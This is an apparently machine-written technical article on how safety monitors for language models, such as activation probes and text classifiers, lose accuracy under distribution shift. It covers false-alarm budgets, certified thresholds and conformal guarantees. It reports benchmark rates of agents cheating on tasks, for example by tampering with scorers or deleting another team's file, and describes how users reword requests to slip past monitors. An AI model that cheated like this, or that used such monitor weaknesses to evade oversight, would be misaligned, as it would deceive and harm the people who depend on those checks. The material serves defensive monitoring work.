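# How well monitors that predict AI behavior keep working under distribution shift

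## What the monitors predict, and how a shift can break them

In AI safety, a monitor is a predictor that scores a language model's input, internal activations or output for an error or an unwanted behavior. Companies use monitors to block requests, halt agents partway through a task, or pass cases to human reviewers. Developers fit a monitor to a fixed collection of examples and choose the score at which it raises an alarm. In use, the monitor must also score cases outside that collection, including new tasks, requests from users who have learned what triggers it, and eventually the behavior of a new version of the model. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a monitor and the data it scores in use.

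### One probe, from prompt to alarm

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes these activations as input.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, built probes to catch harmful requests. They took the activations at one layer, averaged them over the tokens of the prompt, and rescaled each number so that it had mean zero and standard deviation one over the training prompts. Write z(x) for the resulting list for a prompt x. A logistic regression on labelled prompts, half harmful and half harmless, then supplied a weight for each number and a constant, so that every new prompt gets the score

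s(x) = w · z(x) + b.

A high score means that the prompt's activations fall on the same side as those of most harmful training prompts. To turn scores into decisions, Shire and Kim scored a separate calibration set of harmless prompts and put the threshold T at the lowest score that at most 1% of them reached. With 1,000 prompts in the set, T is near the tenth-highest score. The monitor flags any later prompt that scores T or higher.

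A monitor's operating point is its false-positive rate (FPR) and true-positive rate (TPR) at the chosen threshold. The FPR is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and the TPR is the share of cases with the target behavior that it flags. Shire and Kim's probe for Mistral-7B v0.1, a small open model, had an FPR of about 1% and a TPR of about 40% on a prompt collection called Aegis 2.0. When they fitted and tested a probe for the same model on another collection, WildGuardMix, the TPR at the 1% threshold was about 71%. So an operating point describes a monitor on particular data, even before any shift.

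A frozen monitor is one whose weights and threshold stay fixed while the inputs or the model change.

### Targets and signals

Some monitors predict a property of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful. Others predict something about the model or its output. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell right from wrong answers to medical exam questions. They showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was medically correct, and read the activations at the end of that question. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors for several targets, including whether the model will refuse a request and whether an agent will follow an instruction that an attacker planted in a tool's output. Detecting lies is different from detecting wrong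 answers, because a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training is wrong but isn't trying to deceive anyone. A good lie detector should not flag it.

What a monitor predicts matters a good deal once the model changes. A request for help with a poison is equally harmful whichever model receives it, but one model may refuse it while another complies. If the monitor predicts refusal, a model update can therefore change the correct label for the same prompt.

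Monitors also differ in the signal they read:

- Activations, as in the probes above.
- Token probabilities. One can measure how spread out the model's probabilities are over the next token (their entropy), or ask the model whether an answer is correct and read off the probability of "yes".
- Text. Llama Guard, for instance, is a language model that its developers fine-tuned to classify prompts and responses from the words alone.

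In the medical tests, the probe's ranking beat token entropy and self-consistency (how often freshly sampled answers agree with the model's first one) by 6 to 11 points on a 100-point scale, but only matched the "yes" probability. Gao points out that a fixed model computes its activations from its input, so an ideal reader of the full input could predict the target at least as well as a probe on the activations. In practice, a probe can extract information with little compute that a small text classifier might need far more data to find.

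A probe depends on one model because its weights refer to particular positions in that model's activations, whereas a text monitor can read transcripts from any model. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, two generations of a Google model, because the list of activations changed length and the old probe no longer fitted it.

### Ranking, alarms and probabilities

Researchers most often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

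AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻).

Here S⁺ is the score of a random case with the target behavior and S⁻ is the score of a random case without it. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The formula has no threshold, so an operator cannot work out from AUROC how many alarms to expect or how many of them will be false.

A monitor can also have a high AUROC but catch no harmful cases at the threshold an operator needs. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 92% score below every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.92, which most people would call good. But if the operator can flag at most 5% of harmless cases, the threshold has to be above every harmful case's score, so the TPR is zero.

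Gao found a similar failure on AgentDojo, a test of how tool-using agents handle planted instructions. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm budget. Part of the gap arises because Gao computed AUROC over single attempts but set the budget over cases of ten attempts each, where a false alarm on any attempt counted against the budget. The sample was also slightly smaller than the 40 positive cases Gao had required in advance. In the same experiment, thresholds for other monitors were meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate but gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data.

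Some operators want a probability as well as an alarm. A logistic regression converts its score s to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which treats the score as log-odds. Probability calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability should turn out positive. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group cases into bins by stated probability (Mishra and colleagues used ten), find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Values under 0.05 generally count as good. Mishra and colleagues describe their raw probe scores as severely miscalibrated, although the scores ranked answers usefully.

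A calibration set can be used to set a threshold or to map scores to probabilities. Shire and Kim call a guardrail calibrated when its operating point is where the deployer set it, a definition that doesn't involve expected calibration error (ECE).

Ranking, alarms and probabilities can each go wrong without the others. If a probe's threshold is at score 0, or 50%, doubling every score keeps each case's rank and its side of the threshold, but a stated probability of 73% becomes 88%. If instead the harmful scores fall towards the harmless ones, which stay where they are, the FPR stays at exactly 1%, so a team that watches only for false alarms won't notice that AUROC and TPR have fallen.

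### A constant added to every score

The case that causes the most trouble is also the easiest to work through. Let the scores of harmless prompts follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and set the threshold at 2.33, which 1% of them reach. Now an update to the model adds the same amount to every score. For harmless scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

FPR = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ),

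where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the update adds 0.5, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean and the FPR is about 3.4%. If it adds 1, the FPR is about 9.2%. On 100,000 harmless requests a day, the number of false alarms goes from about 1,000 to 3,400 or 9,200.

To see the other quantities, let harmful prompts start out with a mean of 3 and the same spread.

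| Added to every score | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

The AUROC column cannot change, because adding a constant to both scores in a pair never affects which is higher. The upward shifts look like progress to a team that tests only on harmful prompts, since the monitor now catches more of them. The downward shift removes nearly all the false alarms but also halves the detection rate. Shifts also change the predicted probabilities: if the score is a log-odds, adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a case at 50% goes to 73%.

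An upward shift in the harmless scores raises the FPR by a larger factor at stricter thresholds, because they are further out in the tail. Adding 0.5 to the scores multiplies a 5% FPR by about 2.5, a 1% FPR by 3.4 and a 0.1% FPR by almost 5. A wider spread also raises the FPR. If the harmless scores keep their mean but their standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5, a 1% FPR becomes 6%.

Real model updates produce this pattern. In Shire and Kim's main tests, the largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

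### Three kinds of shift and three causes

Here x is the monitor's input, and y is the label for whether the target behavior is present. Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution of x and y changes.

- Covariate shift: the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. The distribution p(x) moves and p(y | x) stays.
- Label shift: the target behavior becomes more or less frequent, but the cases within each class look the same. Here p(y) moves and p(x | y) stays.
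- Concept shift: the relation between what the monitor reads and the target behavior changes, so that the same x now points to a different y.

These definitions overlap slightly. By Bayes' rule, label shift also changes p(y | x), because the same score implies a higher probability of the behavior when the behavior is more common. It is therefore convenient to reserve the term concept shift for changes in p(y | x) that a new base rate cannot explain. Any of the three shifts can also break exchangeability, the assumption that calibration cases and new cases could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. The standard conformal guarantees depend on this assumption.

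Covariate shift can move a monitor's operating point even if the monitor has learned the true relation between inputs and labels everywhere, so that its probabilities stay correct. Suppose a monitor flags 0.5% of ordinary harmless requests and 10.5% of harmless requests about computer security. If security makes up 5% of harmless traffic, the overall FPR is 1%. If the product is then sold to security firms and that share rises to half, the FPR rises to 5.5%, even though each request would get the same score as before. A real probe learns the relation only roughly, and only where it has training data, so its ranking can also fail on unfamiliar inputs.

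An operator usually knows what caused a shift before knowing which kind of shift it is. New tasks bring covariate shift first of all. Mishra and colleagues changed one thing at a time and kept right and wrong answers balanced in every test set, which rules out label shift. AUROC fell by about 0.03 on new medical specialties and 0.10 on new writing styles, but by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other exam collections. The format of the questions did not explain the larger drops, and the researchers suspect that their probe had partly learned the structure of one dataset. If so, this is concept shift, because a pattern in the activations that was associated with wrong answers in the first collection was less strongly associated with them in the next.

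People who adapt to a monitor can cause all three kinds of shift in one afternoon. They reword their harmful requests, which changes the inputs, and send more of them, which changes the base rate. They also reuse the ones that get through, so a low score becomes weaker evidence that a request is harmless than it was on the calibration set.

A new model version is likely to cause concept shift for a probe, because the new weights compute different activations from the same prompt. Other kinds of shift usually accompany it. When Meta updated Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard prompt format gained a default system block, so the model's input text changed along with its weights. Shire and Kim did not try to separate the two effects. A new version may also err or cheat less often than the old one, which is label shift and can also affect a monitor that reads only text.

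### The same operating point at different base rates

Label shift changes the probability that an alarm is correct, even though AUROC, FPR and TPR stay the same. The size of this change is easy to underestimate.

Real base rates vary widely between models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent told to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the other end with 62.8%, according to a Chinese news report on the launch, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*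 (2026).

Now put a monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% on each of these agents. If a share π of runs involves cheating, the share of alarms that are right is

0.80π / (0.80π + 0.05(1 − π)).

In 1,000 runs at the low rate, 8 involve cheating and the monitor flags about 6 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 992 honest runs, so only 11% of its alarms are correct. At the high rate, it flags about 502 cheating runs and 19 honest ones, so 96% of its alarms are correct.

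| Agent | Runs with cheating | Alarms per 1,000 runs | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 56 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 110 | 58% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | about 190 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 521 | 96% |

The absence of an alarm, by contrast, becomes less reliable as cheating becomes more common. Fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the runs that the monitor passes involve cheating when the cheating rate is low, compared with about 26 in 100 when it is high. A reviewer who kept trusting unflagged runs after moving from the first agent to the second would be making a serious mistake, even though the monitor's measured quality had not changed.

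Uncertainty about the base rate also makes the share of correct alarms uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Across that interval, the share of correct alarms ranges from 16% to 58%. These cheating rates were measured on Gray Swan's scenarios, and an agent may cheat more or less often on an operator's own tasks.

Holding TPR and FPR fixed isolates the effect of the base rate, but it assumes that the two agents' cheating looks the same to the monitor, and that their honest work does too. The comparison makes little sense for a probe, since each model would need its own probe. A text monitor could read both agents' transcripts, but a model that rarely cheats may do so less obviously than one that cheats in most runs, and then the TPR would change along with the base rate.

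## Stating the claim and setting an alarm threshold

An operator can do little with a 70% detection rate without also knowing what the monitor was predicting, how many harmless cases it flagged, and whether a simpler monitor would have caught the same cases. Gao lists eight things to specify before testing a monitor and calls the list an Operational Validity Contract. If any of them changes, applying the old result means assuming that the change makes no difference.

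The table shows Gao's choices for AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built it from 97 tasks and 629 security test cases (*AgentDojo*, 2024).

| What to fix | Gao's choice for AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| Target: what the monitor predicts | Whether the agent carries out the planted instruction |
| Information: what a rival monitor could see at that moment | Everything in the agent's visible history, up to the tool output that contains the instruction |
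| Identity: which examples count as the same case and must stay on one side of the data split | The user's task |
| Timing: when the monitor reads | The first call to the model after that tool output, before the agent acts |
| Operational unit: the thing on which one alarm costs something | A security case, attempted ten times |
| Comparator: the baseline to beat | Weighted word and character counts, details of the tools, and three forecasts from a larger language model |
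| Calibration: the population and the rule that set the threshold | 100 separate cases with harmless attempts, and the rule derived below |
| Cost: what alarms and monitoring use up | False alarms per case (Gao did not measure review time or lost work) |

An easy comparison can make a probe look much better than it is. Li, Fan and Zhuang (*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, 2026) tested a probe for planted instructions in an agent that operates a computer. Its AUROC was 0.998 against clean cases but 0.489 against scrambled controls, which is no better than guessing. The probe apparently detected that something unusual was present, malicious or not.

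How much harm an alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict when an agent would fail, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure passed 60%, their system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%.

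To see how a good predictor can do this, let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention. Suppose intervening rescues a share r of those tasks but causes a share d of the others to fail. The success rate then changes by pr − (1 − p)d, so intervention helps only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time without it. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test its success rate rose by 2.8 percentage points.

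Most operators don't know r and d, so they set a budget for false alarms instead. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that review capacity usually determines this budget. A team that can review 200 harmless tasks out of 10,000 a day has a budget of 2%. Budgets are much tighter when an alarm blocks a user. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which protect Anthropic's Claude models, refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats. Gao used budgets of 5% and 10%.

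### False alarms per attempt and per task

A budget of 5% means little until one says 5% of what. Researchers often score a monitor on rows of a dataset, where a row might be one step or one attempt, but a reviewer spends time on whole tasks. Suppose a harmless task gives the monitor n chances to raise an alarm and each chance has a false-positive rate of p. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

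1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chances per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate per task, at 5% per chance | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

To keep the rate per task at 5% over ten independent chances, the rate per chance has to be about 0.5%.

Alarms on different steps of a task are rarely independent, because the steps resemble each other. If the monitor alarms on either all ten steps of a task or none, the rate per task equals the rate per step, p. If no two alarms fall in the same task, the rate per task is np. A 5% rate per step could therefore mean any rate per task from 5% to 50%, and measuring the rate per step on more data doesn't narrow that range. Finding the rate per task requires grouping the steps by task and counting the tasks with at least one alarm.

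Researchers count false alarms over different units. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) counts one false alarm if any step of a safe output crosses the threshold. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts false alarms per successful agent run. At a nominal 10% false-alarm rate, its monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Gao counts false alarms across all attempts at a task, because a system may retry the same task several times and a reviewer may see all the alarms.

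For each AgentDojo case, Gao takes the highest score among the attempts in which the agent behaved safely. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of these scores above the threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is calculated the same way from the attempts in which the agent obeyed the attacker. A case with both kinds of attempt counts towards both rates. These definitions suit a system that may try a task ten times, but not one that runs it once or stops at the first alarm.

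*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) shows that calibrating on the wrong unit can raise a monitor's false alarm rate. Its monitor protects agents that schedule industrial maintenance by checking each window of sensor readings against earlier windows it accepted for the same engine. A threshold meant to flag 5% of clean windows flagged 14% on one dataset. The calibration had treated windows as interchangeable, although neighbouring windows shared 29 of their 30 cycles. Each rejection also left the monitor with an outdated record, which could cause more rejections. When calibrated on whole engine histories instead, the monitor flagged 2.7% of clean windows across all the test data.

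### A threshold with a stated confidence

If the alarm threshold is set at the score that 5% of the harmless calibration cases exceed, the true false-positive rate can still be above 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method 1,000 times, with about 500 harmless cases each time, and the true rate was below 5% in only about half of the runs. Cross-validation did no better. The calibration cases are a random sample, so the threshold they give is too low about as often as it is too high.

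Tong and colleagues therefore choose a stricter threshold, and Gao applies their method to operational units. The procedure is to fit the monitor on other data, score m independent harmless units, and sort the scores from highest to lowest. The monitor then alarms only on scores strictly above Tᵣ, the r-th highest of these scores.

Now let t be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless units exceed, where α is the budget. The true FPR at Tᵣ is over budget only if Tᵣ is below t. That happens only if fewer than r of the calibration units scored above t. Each unit scores above t with probability α, so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution:

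Pr(true FPR > α) = Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, r − 1.

The operator picks a tolerable chance δ of getting a bad calibration sample, often 5%, and takes the largest r for which the sum is at most δ. A larger r means a lower threshold and more detections. Tied scores can only make the true risk smaller than the formula's value, because a score equal to the threshold does not raise an alarm.

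The strictest available choice is r = 1, the highest calibration score. Only the j = 0 term remains, so the condition is (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative, gives the minimum sample:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| False-alarm budget | Harmless units needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

(Tong and colleagues print 45 for the 10% budget and 29 for a 5% budget at 90% confidence. Their own formula gives these two numbers the other way round.)

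A team with only the minimum of 59 units gives up many detections. Its threshold is the highest score, so the true FPR averages 1/60, or 1.7%, and most of the 5% budget goes unused. With 372 units, the rule allows the twelfth-highest score as the threshold, and the average true FPR rises to 3.2%. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% budget, as in a set-up like Shire and Kim's, the simple percentile is near the tenth-highest score, but the certified threshold is the fifth-highest.

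The derivation requires units that are independent of each other and come from the same population as the harmless units in use. Ten attempts at one case therefore count as one unit. The derivation assumes nothing about how good the monitor is or how its scores are distributed. The certificate covers only the average over the population, so a monitor can meet a 5% false-alarm budget overall and still flag 15% of the harmless tasks in one product.

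### When there are too few harmless units

For one of the audits below, Gao had only 23 harmless units. If the threshold were the highest of their 23 scores, there would be a 31% chance that the true false-positive rate was above 5%, and a 9% chance that it was above 10%. Both exceed the 5% chance that Gao allowed. The sample has no higher score to use, so the policy abstains by setting the threshold to infinity, and the monitor never alarms. Its false-positive rate is zero only for that reason, and Gao does not report that zero as a result.

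The simplest remedy is to collect more harmless units. An operator can also accept a larger budget or less confidence, provided they decide this before seeing the test results. A third option is to assume that the scores follow a particular kind of distribution. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, consider a lung cancer dataset with 31 patients in the class that needs protecting, too few for the order-statistic method, which needs 59. They assume that both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, and compute the threshold from that. This works at any sample size, but the threshold then depends on the assumed tail of the distribution, and 31 cases give very little evidence about whether that tail is right.

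Conformal methods can also give a weaker guarantee, which bounds the false-positive rate only on average over calibration sets. This takes only 1/α − 1 calibration units, or 19 for a 5% budget, so Gao's 23 would have been enough. But the 31% chance of exceeding the budget would remain, because calibration sets that give a rate far below the budget offset those that exceed it. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the high-confidence version when a single violation would be serious and there is enough calibration data. That seems right for a monitor that a team will calibrate once and then run for months, since the team draws only one calibration set.

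A monitor can also decline to judge individual cases instead of abstaining on the whole policy. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) uses two thresholds and leaves the cases between them undecided. A human could then review those cases. The method limits both kinds of error among the decided cases, at a stated confidence level, but it still needs labelled calibration data from each class.

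Coarse scores cause a separate problem that more data will not fix. Suppose a language model rates transcripts from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 3% of the harmless ones. Any threshold that flags anything then has an FPR of at least 3%, so the monitor cannot meet a 1% limit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* gives the general rule that this minimum equals the share of harmless cases that get the top score.

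### Certification, separation and transfer

A certified threshold may still catch nothing. Gao separates three questions that a single pass-or-fail result would mix up.

- Can the calibration data certify a threshold? This depends on the number of harmless units, the budget and the confidence level.
- Does the score separate the two classes at that threshold? The certificate uses no positive cases, so only a test on positive cases can answer this.
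- Does the threshold carry over to new data? The certificate assumes that it does.

More harmless units help with certification and let the operator use a less extreme threshold, but they can't separate two classes whose scores overlap. Schirmer and colleagues calibrated the same kind of monitor on two signals for wrong answers to maths problems, and both signals had valid thresholds. At a false-alarm level of about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of the wrong answers when it used a model trained to check each step, and about half when it used the token probabilities of the model that wrote the answers.

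It is hard to confirm from a small test that an alarm threshold carries over to new data. If none of 75 new harmless cases raises an alarm, the 95% interval for the true false-alarm rate still extends to 4.8%. A clear excess of false alarms is more informative because it can show that the threshold has failed to carry over.

### Gao's four audits

Gao applied this procedure to four targets. The text monitors in the table use only what an outside observer could see, and the joint monitors also use activations. All thresholds have 95% confidence.

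| Audit and monitor | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | FPR / TPR at 5% budget | FPR / TPR at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, text | 69 | 0.940 | 0.3% / 38% | 5.0% / 67% |
| High-stakes inputs, joint | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| Refusal, text | 372 | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61% | 11.8% / 74% |
| Refusal, joint | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| AgentDojo, text | 100 | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5% | 20.0% / 58% |
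| AgentDojo, joint | 100 | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, text | 23 | 0.850 | abstains | abstains |
| ST-WebAgentBench, joint | 23 | 0.871 | abstains | abstains |

Gao decided in advance that a usable alarm must catch at least 80% of positive cases at both budgets, and none of the monitors did. The 80% minimum is Gao's own choice, and an operator with a second layer of checks might accept much less.

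**High-stakes inputs.** The data come from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which labels texts by whether the interaction could lead to significant harm. Gao's test inputs are medical. Adding activations raised the TPR by 26 points at the 5% budget (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 8 points at the 10% budget, where the interval includes zero. Only 69 harmless units were available, so the thresholds were very strict and the joint monitor used less than a seventh of its 5% budget. This strictness probably caused some of the missed cases.

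The text baseline here used only words, and a stronger one might close the gap. McKenzie and colleagues found that at a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%, although the probe's AUROC was above 0.95 on their development data. They concluded that neither could work alone where false alarms directly affect users, but that a probe could be a low-compute first filter.

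The refusal monitor predicts, before Llama-3.2-3B starts responding, whether it will refuse a request. Using activations raised the true positive rate by 11 points at the 5% budget and 4 points at 10%, and both intervals exclude zero. The baseline was stronger than the one for high-stakes inputs because it included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model.

In the published data split, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set. On the other 762, the gains were 8 and 3 points, so the overlap does not explain the gains. For both this audit and the high-stakes one, Gao had seen earlier results on the same benchmarks before writing the protocol.

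Gao also retrained the refusal probe to optimize its ranking only where the FPR is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its TPR rose from 78% to 81% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The probe with the higher AUROC was therefore the worse alarm at this budget. The test was exploratory and used data that Gao had already examined. A version aimed at the 5% budget cut the TPR from 72% to 57%, so the method is not yet ready for general use.

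Both agent audits were planned in advance, but they used a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and probes at one layer. On AgentDojo, the monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget. At the same budget, Gao's main probe, which read only the last token, caught 2 cases with no false alarms, and the text monitor caught 2 with two false alarms. With so few cases, 2 out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 1% to 18%.

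At the 10% budget, the main probe flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, a false-alarm rate of 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, even allowing for luck in setting the threshold, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Both sets came from the same benchmark, with the same agent and type of attack, but they used different user tasks. That change alone may have been enough to raise the false-alarm rate to nearly twice the intended 10%.

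The overall rates also hid large differences between kinds of task. At the 5% budget, every detection and both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging app Slack. The text monitor's FPR was 14% on Slack tasks, compared with 2.7% overall.

The number of attempts per case mattered even more. Gao later recalibrated the text monitor for an agent that tries each task only once. At the 5% budget, it caught 36% of positive cases, compared with 5% with ten attempts. At the 10% budget, it caught between 5% and 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used. An operator therefore can't apply a detection rate from a benchmark with retries to an agent that runs once.

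*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) contains 375 tasks for agents that use web applications, with rules such as asking for confirmation before deleting a record. Gao used the tasks set in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, and tried to predict before each browser action whether the task would fail. Predictions from activations alone had an AUROC of 0.874. The joint monitor beat the text monitor by only 0.02, with an interval that includes zero.

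Many of these tasks are variants of one template, so Gao counted each template as one unit. That left 23 harmless units for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% budget. The test data had 2,237 scored browser steps but only 28 harmless templates, and recording more steps from the same templates would not have added units.

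## What a conformal guarantee promises and what voids it

A certified threshold holds only if the harmless cases in deployment come from the same population as the calibration cases. Conformal prediction, which uses a calibration set to attach an error rate to any predictor's output, makes nearly the same assumption. Papers that promise a monitor with guarantees often use this method.

### From calibration scores to accepted labels

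In split conformal prediction, the usual version, developers keep the calibration cases separate from the training data. Suppose a probe predicts whether a model will refuse each request by assigning one probability to "refuse" and another to "comply".

1. Freeze the probe and choose a tolerated error rate α, here 0.1.
2. For each of n calibration requests, see what the model really did. The score is one minus the probability that the probe gave to that outcome, so a high score means a bad prediction.
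3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new request, compute the score of each possible label and accept every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration requests, k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.62, the procedure accepts any label with a probability of at least 0.38. A new request with probabilities of 0.70 for "refuse" and 0.30 for "comply" gets only the label "refuse". A request with 0.55 for "refuse" and 0.45 for "comply" gets both labels, which amounts to "don't know". If the threshold were 0.35 instead, a label would need a probability of at least 0.65, and the second request would get no label.

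If k is larger than n, even the highest calibration score is too low, so the threshold is infinite and the procedure accepts every label. This happened in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) with 82 calibration cases and α = 0.01, because k = ⌈83 × 0.99⌉ = 83.

### Why the 90th score gives 90%

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set of accepted labels contains the true one with a probability of at least 1 − α. This probability is called coverage. The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which is true if they are all drawn at random from one fixed population.

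Under exchangeability, when the new request's score for its true label is ranked with the 99 calibration scores, it is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places. It is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when it is in one of the first 90 places, which has a probability of 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability. The result doesn't depend on how good the probe is. Even a useless probe gets 90% coverage, but it does so by accepting both labels most of the time.

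An alarm can use the same argument with harmless calibration cases only. For a new case with score s, count the calibration scores that are at least as high and compute

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1).

The monitor raises an alarm if p ≤ α. With 99 harmless calibration cases and α = 5%, it flags a new case if at most four calibration scores are at least as high. A new harmless case has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top five of 100.

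*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested this on classifiers for unwanted email, with 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and a target of 1% false alarms. With a threshold chosen on an ordinary validation set, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails. The conformal threshold cut this to 0.8%, but the true positive rate (TPR) fell from 94% to 88%. GPT-4o also met the target, but its TPR fell from 89% to 56%. It gave only ten distinct scores, which left few possible thresholds.

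Exchangeability is easy to break even before the distribution shifts. If developers tune the probe on the calibration cases, those cases get better scores than new ones will. How a team finds calibration cases can also make them unrepresentative. Bista and colleagues point out that "confirmed legitimate" emails are not a random sample, since each was included because a filter cleared it, an analyst reviewed it or a customer vouched for it. The same must be true of most collections of confirmed harmless requests. An operator who calibrates on cases that the old monitor passed leaves out the harmless cases that look most suspicious.

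### What the average leaves out

The 90% is an average over calibration sets, over cases, and over whatever the monitor does when it is unsure.

Certified order-statistic thresholds control the first of these risks, an unlucky calibration set. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 points, and a little under half of all sets give less than 90% coverage.

Coverage can also differ between groups, so a change in the mix of groups can lower overall coverage, just as a larger share of security requests raised the FPR in the earlier example. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) explains that guaranteeing 90% coverage within a group requires exchangeability within that group and enough calibration cases from it.

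Standard conformal prediction doesn't always miss its target by much when the mix of groups changes. When *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) changed the mix in a test of hallucination detection, the standard method still roughly met its target on average, though its results varied more from one mix to another than those of a method that adapts to the mix.

The third omission matters most for monitors that can defer. Suppose a probe with a valid 90% guarantee outputs a single label on 30% of requests and both labels on the rest. Outputting both labels never counts as an error, so all the errors that the guarantee allows can fall on the 30%. Errors on 10% of all requests would then be errors on a third of the single-label requests, and a user who acts only on those labels would see 67% accuracy.

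### Probes that predict what a model will do

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 8B to explain its reasoning before answering. They built a linear probe that predicted the model's eventual answer from the activations at the last input token, in layer 18 of 32. If the probe's highest probability reached a cutoff, the system returned the predicted answer and skipped the explanation. Otherwise, the model wrote its explanation and answered as usual.

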